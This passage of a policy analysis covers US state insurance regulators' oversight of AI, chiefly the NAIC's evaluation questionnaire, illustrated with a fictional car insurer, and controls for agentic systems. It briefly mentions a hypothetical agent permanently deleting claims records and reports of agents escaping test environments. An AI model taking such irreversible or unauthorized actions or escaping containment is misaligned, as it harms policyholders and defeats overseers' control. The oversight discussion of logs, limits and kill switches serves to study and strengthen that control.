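For an insurer, the pilot may differ little from an examination. Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice to companies, describes the request as a chance to build trust with regulators but also as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence what examiners look at later. A worrying answer to a separate questionnaire could therefore lead to a full examination.

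### Exhibit A: counting systems and models

Suppose a fictional car insurer, Millbrook Auto, receives version 5.0 of the questionnaire from its domestic regulator. Millbrook sets prices with two generalized linear models, one for how often drivers claim and one for how much each claim costs. A random forest recommends which applicants to accept. In claims, a neural network estimates repair costs from photographs and suggests to the adjuster how much to pay, and a language model summarizes the adjusters' notes.

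Exhibit A is a table with 13 rows for different parts of the business, from marketing to reinsurance. Millbrook must first count its AI systems, then the AI models inside them that have a "direct consumer impact" or a "material financial impact." It reports GLMs, generative or agentic models, and other machine-learning models separately. The regulator chooses how far back to look for new systems, in this case 12 months.

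| Part of the business | AI systems in use | Added in past 12 months | Models with direct consumer impact | Models with material financial impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratemaking | 1 | 0 | 2 GLMs | 2 GLMs |
| Underwriting | 1 | 1 | 1 other model | None |
| Claims | 2 | 1 | 1 other model | 1 other model |

The language model is missing from the last two columns. A model has a direct consumer impact if it automates a decision or "augments" one by suggesting an answer to the person making it. Millbrook's summaries only "support" a decision, because they provide information without recommending anything. But if a summary leaves out the driver's account of the accident, the adjuster may pay less. Regulators would see that Millbrook has a second claims system but would have to ask what it does.

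The count could omit a simple program in the same way. The drafters defined an AI model as something that learns from data. Cigna's PxDx, which checked claims against a fixed list, might count as an AI system but probably not as an AI model, so the columns on consumer impact could omit it.

The second part of Exhibit A is more useful because it covers the insurer's model inventory. Millbrook would describe each model, its effect on consumers and finances, and its "inherent risk" (the risk before any controls). Millbrook would also explain how it assesses risk. If it already keeps an inventory, it can offer that instead of filling in the table.

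Regulators then decide whether to continue. If an examination concerns claims and Millbrook uses no AI there, they can stop at Exhibit A.

### Exhibit B: the AIS Program

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program described in the model bulletin. Regulators can use a narrative version or a checklist.

In the narrative version, Millbrook would submit the program itself and explain how it works, including who maintains it, what the board hears about it, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it. For systems that affect consumers, Millbrook would say whether a human is involved, how it finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced them. It would also explain how it assesses a system's autonomy and whether the system's actions can be reversed.

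The checklist has 16 items on the program's contents, such as privacy, employee training and consumer complaints about AI. Millbrook gives the document and page number for each one. If its program has no procedure for tracking complaints about AI, Millbrook must separately describe how it handles them. Regulators added the page references in version 5.0. These let an examiner check an answer in minutes and make it harder for an insurer to claim a control it has not documented.

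If Millbrook has no such procedure, that is not a violation in itself, just as under the bulletin, because the drafters wrote that the questions "are not intended to be interpreted as creating new requirements" for AIS Programs. An examiner could still ask to see recent complaints.

### Exhibit C: high-risk models

Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model. Millbrook sets the criteria for high risk, and the only model it rates as high-risk is the random forest that recommends which applicants to accept.

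| Question | Millbrook's answer |
|---|---|
| Who developed the model, and can Millbrook modify it? | A vendor developed it; Millbrook cannot modify it |
| Does it automate, augment or support decisions? | Augment |
| How does Millbrook test its outputs? | "We check accuracy every quarter and have found no unfair discrimination" |
| When did Millbrook last test it? | June 2026 |
| Has any regulator acted against Millbrook over it? | No |

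Millbrook's answer on testing would tell an examiner very little. The company might have compared acceptance rates by estimated race, or only confirmed that race was not an input. The form lists accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination as examples of what a company might discuss, but it does not ask for results, specify a method or set a pass mark. Colorado's draft test for life insurers had faults, but it would have produced numbers that an official could check.

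A state is allowed to add questions to fill this gap. For instance, it could ask Millbrook for acceptance rates by estimated race and the method used to estimate race. But a department that does not know what to ask for is likely to use the standard form unchanged.

If Millbrook rates its photo model as "moderate" risk, it may expect to leave the model out of Exhibit C. However, the regulator chooses which models to ask about and can use the inventory from Exhibit A to find others. This makes it less of a weakness that insurers set the criteria, provided that someone at the department reads the inventory critically.

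The question about regulators' actions covers informal agreements, voluntary compliance plans, investigations and fines. It could be especially valuable because one state could learn from the answer about a problem that another had settled quietly. The drafters limited the question to what the law permits a company to disclose, so the answer may leave out some confidential agreements.

### Exhibit D: 25 types of data

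Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, including aerial images, criminal convictions, education, income, social media, facial recognition and voice analysis. It also has a final category that regulators can define. For each type its models use, Millbrook describes how the models use it and says whether the data come from its own records or from a vendor, which it must name.

Millbrook would report a credit-based insurance score, driving data from a phone app, vehicle characteristics, addresses and past claims. The vendors' names could help regulators trace shared suppliers, but Exhibit D does not measure how heavily a model relies on each source.

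One row combines age, gender and race or ethnicity, although the law treats them very differently. Millbrook would have to say in its description that it uses only age and gender, and a regulator who just counted completed rows could misread the answer.

Regulators can use the form to identify a source that deserves further study, but it does not collect the claims data needed to test whether that source is a proxy for race.

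### What "optional" means

All four exhibits are labeled optional, meaning regulators can choose whether to use them. An insurer that receives them under a state's examination powers may have to answer. The model bulletin describes records that an insurer should have, and the supplement goes further by giving examiners a routine way to request them.

The questionnaire is meant to help regulators identify an insurer's risks and decide what to examine next. It includes no examples of good or bad answers and no score that should lead to further work, so two examiners could read the same account of Millbrook's testing and reach opposite conclusions.

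Hilton reported in October 2025 that consumer advocates considered the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance." Birny Birnbaum's objection that the bulletin did not make insurers measure anything also applies to Exhibit C. The questionnaire could help regulators find models they had never heard of, especially in claims and life insurance, but it would not show whether customers of similar risk get similar treatment.

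### Should GLMs count?

The longest-running technical dispute is over whether to include GLMs. In a July 21, 2026, letter published by the NAIC, the ACLI objected that including them would greatly expand insurers' reporting without helping regulators much. It wanted to exclude GLMs and generalized additive models, a related technique in which the effect of a variable such as age can follow a curve. People can inspect the structure of both, and the ACLI said regulators may already review such models through rate filings and examinations.

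The argument about rate filings is weak when life insurers make it, because regulators often never see their underwriting models. It is stronger for car insurance in a state where regulators approve rates in advance. In such a state, Millbrook would be describing two GLMs that the department might already have in a filing.

The ACLI also cited an analysis by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the European Union's insurance supervisor. EIOPA concluded that the risks of these models come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the type of model. This conclusion supports exempting GLMs from rules aimed at opaque algorithms. But it could equally justify including them in the supplement, which is largely about governance and business practices.

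Regulators kept generalized linear models (GLMs) in version 5.0 but gave them separate columns in Exhibit A. They wrote that GLMs can also cause unfair discrimination and need good data, validation and monitoring. An examiner who sees that an insurer uses nothing more complex can choose not to ask further questions. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the pilot as growing. The ACLI's July letter suggests that insurers already read version 4.0 as covering GLMs, so the new text may have changed their obligations less than the headline implies.

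The separate columns also let regulators include or exclude GLMs consistently, which the NAIC's earlier surveys of insurers had not done.

### Materiality: whose money?

The ACLI wrote that the term "material financial impact" had caused companies "significant confusion" during the pilot. Version 5.0 ties the term to the NAIC's handbook for financial examiners, which defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. Either the regulator sets the amount or the insurer uses its own and explains it.

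Suppose an error could cost Millbrook $3 million in its underwriting model, $6 million in its photo model, and $20 million in either GLM. Millbrook would report three models with a material financial impact under a $5 million threshold and all four under a $2 million threshold. If states choose different thresholds, their counts cannot be added up or compared, even for the same company.

Financial materiality is also a poor measure of harm to customers. If a faulty model overcharged 10,000 drivers by $100 each, Millbrook would collect an extra $1 million. The error would fall below either threshold and improve the company's finances until someone discovered it. Exhibit A reduces this problem by separately counting models that directly affect consumers. But under the instructions for Exhibit C, insurers should also consider materiality when rating a model's risk. The instructions don't include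 a method for applying this financial test to customer harm.

The ACLI proposed counting any system that could cause "a significant operational loss" or directly affect financial statements. This would have avoided a fixed dollar amount but let each company decide what "significant" means. The regulators' version at least requires a number that an examiner can question.

### Confidentiality and duplicate requests

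The ACLI wanted explicit confidentiality protections for companies in the pilot. In version 5.0, regulators promise to keep answers confidential "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority," and the drafters tell regulators to cite the laws that apply. The protection therefore depends on the state's law and on the authority the department uses to request the answers. Answers given during an examination usually have strong protection, but answers to a separate questionnaire could have less if the department does not rely on its examination powers. Some states in the pilot may therefore have offered insurers better protection than others.

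Insurers also feared answering the same questions many times. The ACLI asked for language allowing a company to give several states the same submission if their requests were similar and close together in time. Under version 5.0, a company can point out that it has already given the information to any state's department, and regulators "may accept" the earlier answer if it is still current, but they are not required to.

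States' freedom to edit the form makes this harder. If one department asks Millbrook about systems added in the past 12 months and another about the past 24, Millbrook has to prepare two tables. A fixed national form would be easier to complete and compare, but would prevent a state from adding the discrimination test that the standard questions lack. A common core with optional additions would serve both purposes. Version 5.0 instead tells regulators to customize the exhibits themselves, mainly to narrow the questions for a limited examination.

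On smaller points, regulators met the ACLI partway:

| ACLI's request in July 2026 | In version 5.0? |
|---|---|
| Define "AI model" | Yes |
| Remove legal work and services for agents from Exhibit A | Yes |
| Exclude GLMs | No |
| Say which questions are for market conduct examinations and which for financial ones | No |
| Define systems "currently in use" as those used in the past 12 months | No |
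| Delete Exhibit D, or limit it to high-risk systems | No |

The ACLI called Exhibit D burdensome and of limited value, and argued that it overlapped with the NAIC's separate work on vendors. It does overlap, but the July draft of the vendor framework leaves out life and health insurance. If regulators deleted Exhibit D, they would lose a standard way to ask those insurers where their data come from.

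### What the pilot has revealed so far

Ommen said in December 2025 that ten insurers were set to take part, as Hilton reported. The NAIC does not appear to have published the final number, the companies' names or their answers. Ten would be a reasonable number for testing whether insurers understand the questions, but far too few to estimate how well the industry controls its models.

The pilot states planned to survey the participating companies until September 30. Houdek said in August that written feedback had already arrived and would be used in the next revision. Nicole Crockett of Florida said that close cooperation among the states had made the pilot effective. Both are organizers of the pilot, and no independent evaluation appears to be public.

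The changes that NAIC staff made for version 5.0 are the clearest evidence of what went wrong. They separated questions about systems from questions about models, explained how to use materiality, and replaced references to a "governance framework" with references to the AIS Program. Version 4.0 had also assumed that companies would provide some documents without being asked directly, so an insurer could have answered every question and still not have sent the model inventory, the most useful document.

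During the pilot, regulators often sent a company several exhibits at once in order to test them. Staff expect later requests to be narrower. The burden on companies may therefore have been heavier than in an ordinary inquiry, and the pilot provided little evidence of whether examiners would choose the right exhibits on their own.

At a February meeting, a participant stressed the importance of regularly reporting feedback and experience from the pilot to the public, according to NAIC minutes (2026). Regulators gave updates, but these mostly covered the schedule and the form. Without identifying companies or revealing how their models work, regulators could publish how many insurers had a complete inventory, how many had tested a model for discrimination, and how often an answer led to further questions.

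### No record of adoption

The working group aimed to adopt the supplement at the NAIC's 2026 Fall National Meeting, which was under way by November 15, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Washington state Insurance Commissioner Kuderer elected chair of National Association of Insurance* (2026). The pilot and company survey were due to end in September, which left little time before the meeting. Regulators planned to use the results in version 6.0 in October, then collect comments and prepare version 7.0 for a vote.

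The last confirmed step is the presentation of version 5.0 on August 31, 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public record of version 6.0, version 7.0 or a vote. The NAIC may have adopted a later version whose record is still hard to find, or the schedule may have slipped, as it did for the vendor framework. The supplement would be optional for each state even if the NAIC adopted it.

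Houdek stepped down as Wisconsin's commissioner on December 4, and Governor-elect David Crowley will be able to choose a permanent successor, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026). If the supplement is unfinished, someone else will have to lead the remaining work.

At least one pilot state, California, has begun another inquiry. In November, its insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). California may have good reasons to want information from more companies than the pilot reached, but its request adds to insurers' concern about answering similar questions repeatedly.

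The delay also affects the debate over a model law on AI. Ommen wanted to learn from the questionnaire before deciding whether the states needed such a law. Regulators in the twelve pilot states now have some evidence from it, but legislators and consumer groups elsewhere must debate the law without that evidence.

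## Generative and agentic AI: how far behind are the rules?

State insurance departments built their oversight of AI around models that make predictions, such as how often a driver will have an accident. Insurers now also use systems that write text, and some are trying out systems that carry out tasks. At the NAIC's August 2026 meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators how this changes the controls a company needs, according to the minutes.

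Imsirovic distinguished three kinds of AI. Predictive AI scores, ranks or classifies. Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary of a claim file, and can sound confident when it is wrong. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal, and can look up information, update records and move work along without a person deciding each step.

### When software can act

Rate review depends on a filed pricing model staying the same. Once a department approves a table of multipliers, the insurer must use that table to set premiums until it files a new one, and an official can recalculate any customer's premium. An agentic system is much less stable than a filed table.

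Suppose Millbrook Auto, the fictional car insurer from the questionnaire example, stops using a language model to summarize adjusters' notes and replaces it with an agent. The agent reads each claim, orders a repair estimate and pays claims below $5,000. It runs on a language model that Millbrook rents from a technology company.

The technology company may update its model overnight. Millbrook has changed nothing, but its agent may now misread a policy clause about rental cars. If the agent handles 400 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it will make about 720 mistakes in the 90 days between quarterly accuracy checks. Imsirovic wanted to know whether an insurer retests a system after a vendor's update. He acknowledged that retesting can depend on contract terms that insurers may find hard to obtain, such as notice of important updates.

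The agent can also become more capable while the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which advanced models attempted multi-step cyberattacks. Letting the models process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million improved their performance by 59% without retraining. Millbrook might give its agent more attempts at each task, access to more records or a higher payment limit. An inventory that lists only the model's name and version would not show these changes. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment.

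An agent's errors can build up over a long task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99^20). Testing any single step would show 99% accuracy, even though almost one task in five would contain an error. In practice, an early error can also cause later ones before anyone intervenes.

An insurer can usually refund an overcharge, but some actions by AI systems cannot be undone. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information, which staff can correct, with an agent that permanently deletes the company's claims records to free storage space. He compared the deletion to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company disabled computers at airlines and other businesses.

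### What insurers are using

The urgency of these problems depends on how far insurers have adopted the technology, and the evidence on that is thin. Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, a law firm's review, dates the first agentic pilots in insurance to early 2025. By the middle of that year, trade publications and consulting firms had documented real use in claims, fraud detection and underwriting. Consulting firms often sell advice on adopting AI, so they have some reason to emphasize early examples.

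Imsirovic described more modest use a year later. Agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots, and most of the deployments he saw were in low-stakes roles, such as answering common questions or helping with research. In underwriting, insurers typically used AI to turn documents into structured data, and in claims they used it to summarize files for adjusters. New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, similarly told legislators in its *Assembly Hearing on AI in Underwriting and Pricing Testimony* (2025) that financial companies rarely deployed AI fully without manual processes as a backup.

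These accounts are plausible, but they rest heavily on what companies choose to disclose. AM Best has no formal process for collecting data on AI governance, and insurers have good reason to appear careful to the agency that rates them. When Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether written procedures were beginning to appear, Imsirovic replied that he had not seen much documentation. Insurers most consistently told him that a human was in the loop. That does not ensure careful review, since Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial.

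### Matching the controls to the stakes

Imsirovic advised regulators to consider both how much a system can do on its own and how much its output matters.

| Type of use | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Assists a person, lower stakes | Underwriting research | Basic governance, with a person close to the process |
| Assists a person, higher stakes | Claim summaries for adjusters | A reviewer with enough information, time and authority to question the result |
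| More autonomous, operational effects | Narrowly defined changes to policies | Clear limits, a log of actions, and errors that the company can contain and reverse |
| More autonomous, higher stakes | Paying claims or making underwriting decisions | Human override, logs, a way to undo actions, and clear limits on what the system may do |

The NAIC's August draft questionnaire is more lenient about claim summaries, because Millbrook could leave its summarizing model out of the count of models that directly affect consumers.

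Otherwise, the model bulletin and the questionnaire address many of these issues, because both apply to agents and the questionnaire includes questions about autonomy and reversibility.

The weakness is that an insurer can answer by describing its policy. Imsirovic wanted evidence that the company had tested an agent's permissions, that the logs were complete enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and that somebody had the authority to override it. He also wanted a kill switch that returns the process to a safe state. An examiner could usefully ask for a recent case in which a person stopped the system or changed its result.

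Mary Block of Vermont likened an agent to a nonhuman employee who needs supervision. She thought insurers should plan for shutting one down as they would for the sudden loss of a key employee. If Millbrook stops its agent at noon, for example, staff need to know which claims it has left unfinished, and the company needs enough adjusters to take over 400 claims a day. An insurer that has cut its claims staff may have too few people to take over the agent's work, even if the kill switch itself works.

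### Connecticut proposes a way to stop agents

Connecticut has proposed rules that address this kind of control. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026) reports that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions.

Connecticut was the third state to adopt the NAIC's model bulletin, after Alaska and New Hampshire, according to JD Supra. The Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) announced its version that February. It sets out guidelines for governing AI and the records examiners may request from insurers. The NAIC's template only encourages insurers to test their models, so a duty to keep testing them would go well beyond it. The department's power to enforce that duty will depend on whether it issues a binding regulation or another bulletin.

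To halt an unauthorized action, an insurer first has to decide which actions it authorizes. The proposal could therefore lead Millbrook to write down what its agent may read, change and pay for. However, stopping an agent does not recover money it has already sent or records it has deleted, so the insurer would still need to limit what the agent is able to do.

The value of ongoing testing depends on when the tests run and what they cover. Testing after every vendor update would catch the rental car error much sooner than a fixed annual test. Insurers could begin quickly if the tests cover only accuracy, but if they also cover unfair discrimination, Connecticut will face the questions that have delayed Colorado.

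### California, New York and Texas

California is still collecting information. According to the California Department of Insurance's *2026 Press Releases* (2026), the department began its effort to establish consumer safeguards for AI on November 13. It is surveying insurers about how they use and govern AI, the role of vendors, and how AI has affected their operations. Insurance Journal reported that the department will use the results to decide whether it needs additional safeguards, transparency standards or guidance. A virtual workshop on December 15 is open to consumers, researchers, technology developers and insurers. Survey answers are not due until December 30, so workshop participants will have to comment without the results.

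California's department had already surveyed more than 50 property and casualty insurers about automated decision tools, according to JD Supra, partly to help it develop guidance or rules. It had also held a workshop intended to lead to rules on the "responsible governance and use" of such tools, the agents' association IIABCal reported. The new survey will protect consumers only if the department acts on the answers.

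California acted faster on a related matter. In June 2026, the California Department of Insurance announced a hearing on a solvency regulation meant partly to protect consumers from "misuse of artificial intelligence" (*‘Resilience is a global responsibility’*, 2026). It finalized the regulation in October. Insurers must now assess how AI, climate change, cyberattacks and other long-term risks could affect their finances, and report on their preparations. Companies with more than $50 million in annual premiums nationwide face additional requirements (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026). The regulation requires planning and disclosure, which are much easier to define than a fair price.

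New York has moved from relying on existing law to asking whether AI agents raise new problems. In December 2025 testimony, the state's Department of Financial Services compared AI to an automatic transmission, which does not change the traffic laws that apply to a car. The comparison fits a pricing model better than an agent, which is more like a self-driving car, and many states did write new laws for self-driving cars.

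In May 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services issued two letters on cybersecurity risks from advanced AI models, without creating new legal requirements, according to Willkie's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). In June, its acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, spoke publicly about how consumer protections should apply to AI agents that make purchases, as Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce* describes. Around the start of December, the department formally requested information about agents that deal with consumers. Its questions cover uses and risks, data and training, controls on agents' actions, and cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026).

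New York's request also covers agents that work for customers, for instance by comparing products and prices. Such an agent could weaken price optimization, the practice of charging people more if they are unlikely to shop around. But if the agent understates the customer's mileage on an application, a regulator or court may have to decide whether the customer is responsible.

Texas issued a new bulletin on June 12, 2026. The NAIC's map, dated six weeks earlier, still listed the state's 2020 guidance. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) cites state laws on corporate governance and rates, as the NAIC's template does. It also cites the law that reserves certain acts for licensed people and companies, which could matter for an AI system that sells policies as well as answering questions.

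### How long the states have taken

The rules described in earlier sections took anywhere from a few months to more than five years.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period opens on the NAIC model bulletin, July 2023 | Adoption by the NAIC, December 2023 | About 5 months |
| First state bulletin against price optimization, October 2014 | NAIC white paper, November 2015 | 13 months |
| Report on Cigna's PxDx, March 2023 | California's ban on denials by software takes effect, January 2025 | 21 months |
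| Colorado's statute on outside data, July 2021 | Governance rule for life insurers takes effect, November 2023 | 28 months |
| NAIC model bulletin, December 2023 | Half the states have issued a version | 30 months if the Texas bulletin counts |
| First draft of the NAIC questionnaire, July 2025 | Adoption by the NAIC | No record of it after 17 months |
| Colorado's statute on outside data, July 2021 | A discrimination test in force | None after 65 months |

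The NAIC's May 2026 map showed that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the model bulletin. Texas would be the 25th state if the NAIC treats Texas's new bulletin as a version of the model. The questionnaire may have been delayed partly because of the pilot. In August, the NAIC cautioned that some states might not finish the pilot by September 30, according to PYMNTS.

Imsirovic gave regulators two measures of how quickly agents are developing, both from a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The study covered more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system, such as by editing a file, rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers through which an agent can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in one year.

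Agents therefore went from mostly looking things up to mostly taking actions in about the time the NAIC has spent on its questionnaire. This comparison exaggerates the danger to policyholders, though, because the study covered software developers in general, and insurers appear to be adopting agents much more slowly. The growth from 46 servers also looks dramatic because the starting number was so small, and a server that can make payments may make few of them.

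A rule does not have to change each time the technology does. The ban on unfairly discriminatory rates dates from the 1940s and still applies to a neural network. In 2025, Pennsylvania relied on existing law to stop the surcharge for an "unknown" territory. The time a state takes to write a new rule is therefore only a rough guide to how long customers go without protection. It is a better guide where existing law has no suitable rule, such as one requiring tests for proxy discrimination or limits on what an AI agent may do.

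### Have central regulators been faster?

If dividing authority among fifty states caused the delay, more centralized regulators should have done better. The closest counterpart to the NAIC's bulletin is the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors to clarify how existing insurance law applies to AI. Like the bulletin, it calls for controls in proportion to the risk.

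EIOPA released its draft on February 10, 2025, according to Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Act and Insurance Sector Overview*, and published the final opinion on August 6. The process took about six months, slightly longer than the NAIC's, which had finished 20 months earlier. EIOPA had the advantage of reaching the supervisors of all 27 member countries at once with one document. But those supervisors still have to apply it. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems*, an Irish law firm's summary, gives the Central Bank of Ireland as an example. The European arrangement is therefore less centralized than it appears.

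The EU's AI Act is a better test because it is binding law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, less than three months before Colorado's governor signed the state's insurance statute. The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Companies that develop these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Insurers that use the systems must monitor them and assess their effects on fundamental rights.

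These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, 63 months after the proposal. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. A delay until December 2027 would extend the wait to 79 months.

The AI Act also does not settle the issue that has stalled Colorado, because it sets no limit on how large a price gap between groups may be. It does require developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, and under strict conditions it allows them to use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct that bias. A European life insurer's supplier may therefore have a clearer legal basis for using real data on ethnicity, while an American insurer often has to guess from names and addresses. Car and home insurance are not on the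 Act's high-risk list. EIOPA's opinion covers AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, according to *EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management*, which describes the draft.

The EU has done more than the states to regulate the companies behind language models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to businesses that build products on them. The NAIC's draft framework for vendors is voluntary and apparently would not cover a supplier like the one behind Millbrook's agent. Some state officials think this part of the problem needs a national law. In September 2026, 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems after reports of agents escaping their test environments (Connecticut Daily Intel,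 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*).

In April 2011, more than 12 years before the NAIC's bulletin, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. They told banks to have independent people validate models, to monitor the results and to apply the same principles to products bought from vendors. The third main federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, did not adopt the guidance until June 2017, more than six years later. The NAIC's bulletin spread faster, reaching 24 states in two years.

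The 2011 guidance also defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition suits a credit score but is a poor fit for an agent that writes to customers or moves money. Bank regulators started on model governance earlier than insurance regulators, but their early guidance, like rules for insurance pricing, was poorly suited to agents.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of centralization. The AI Act covers many industries and had to satisfy both the European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries, while Colorado regulated one industry. Banks also had a strong reason to act in 2011, soon after a financial crisis. Still, the comparisons make it hard to argue that a central regulator would necessarily have been faster.

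### What accounts for the delay

Colorado had a statute, a regulator with power to make rules, and no need for any other state's consent, so fragmentation cannot explain its missing test. The statute probably caused part of the delay, because it requires separate work on each type of insurance.

Fragmentation better explains why protections are uneven and weak. Half the states had not issued the model bulletin by May 2026, and the commissioners left proxy discrimination out of its text because they disagreed about it. Fragmentation also makes the states depend on each other's work. In September 2026, Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, criticized Delaware's regulators for failing to catch misclassified loans at two life insurers. The companies had disclosed that more than $20 billion in loans should have been labeled as loans to affiliated parties. Insurance Journal's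 *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that the NAIC, answering questions from a U.S. senator, defended the state system as able to adapt to changing markets. The dispute did not involve AI, but other states would rely on an insurer's home-state regulator in much the same way if it reviewed the insurer's AI controls during a financial examination.

Technical difficulty seems to explain the longest delays better. States moved fairly quickly when they asked for a procedure, such as a written AI program or a doctor's decision, or when an existing principle settled the question, as with price optimization. Colorado has struggled because it has to measure discrimination without knowing customers' race and then decide how much is too much. Better statistics can help with the measurement, but deciding how much to allow is a political choice. The EU's late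 technical standards suggest that a central authority faces similar problems when it tries to turn a broad duty into something companies can test.

Industry opposition is hard to separate from technical difficulty. In Colorado, life insurers objected to a draft test that had real statistical flaws, but their alternative would have missed some of the discrimination the state wanted to find. The NAIC adopted its model bulletin in about five months despite industry complaints about bias and vendor audits. The clearest effect of opposition may be on what the rules contain. The vendor framework, for example, became narrower and voluntary after insurers and vendors commented.

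A lack of staff probably slows enforcement more than it slows drafting. A small committee can write a bulletin, but somebody in each state has to read insurers' answers and recognize a bad one. Staffing may also have affected Colorado's timetable, since the Division was working on three types of insurance at once, but nobody has published enough about its staff or internal decisions to show how much.

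Many of the controls that agents need are procedural. A state could require Millbrook to log its agent's actions, cap the agent's payments and name a person who can stop it, without first deciding what counts as a fair price. The state would still need examiners who can tell whether the controls work. Connecticut's proposed mechanism for halting unauthorized actions is the kind of rule that states have finished in months or a few years. Its testing requirement could take much longer if it covers discrimination.
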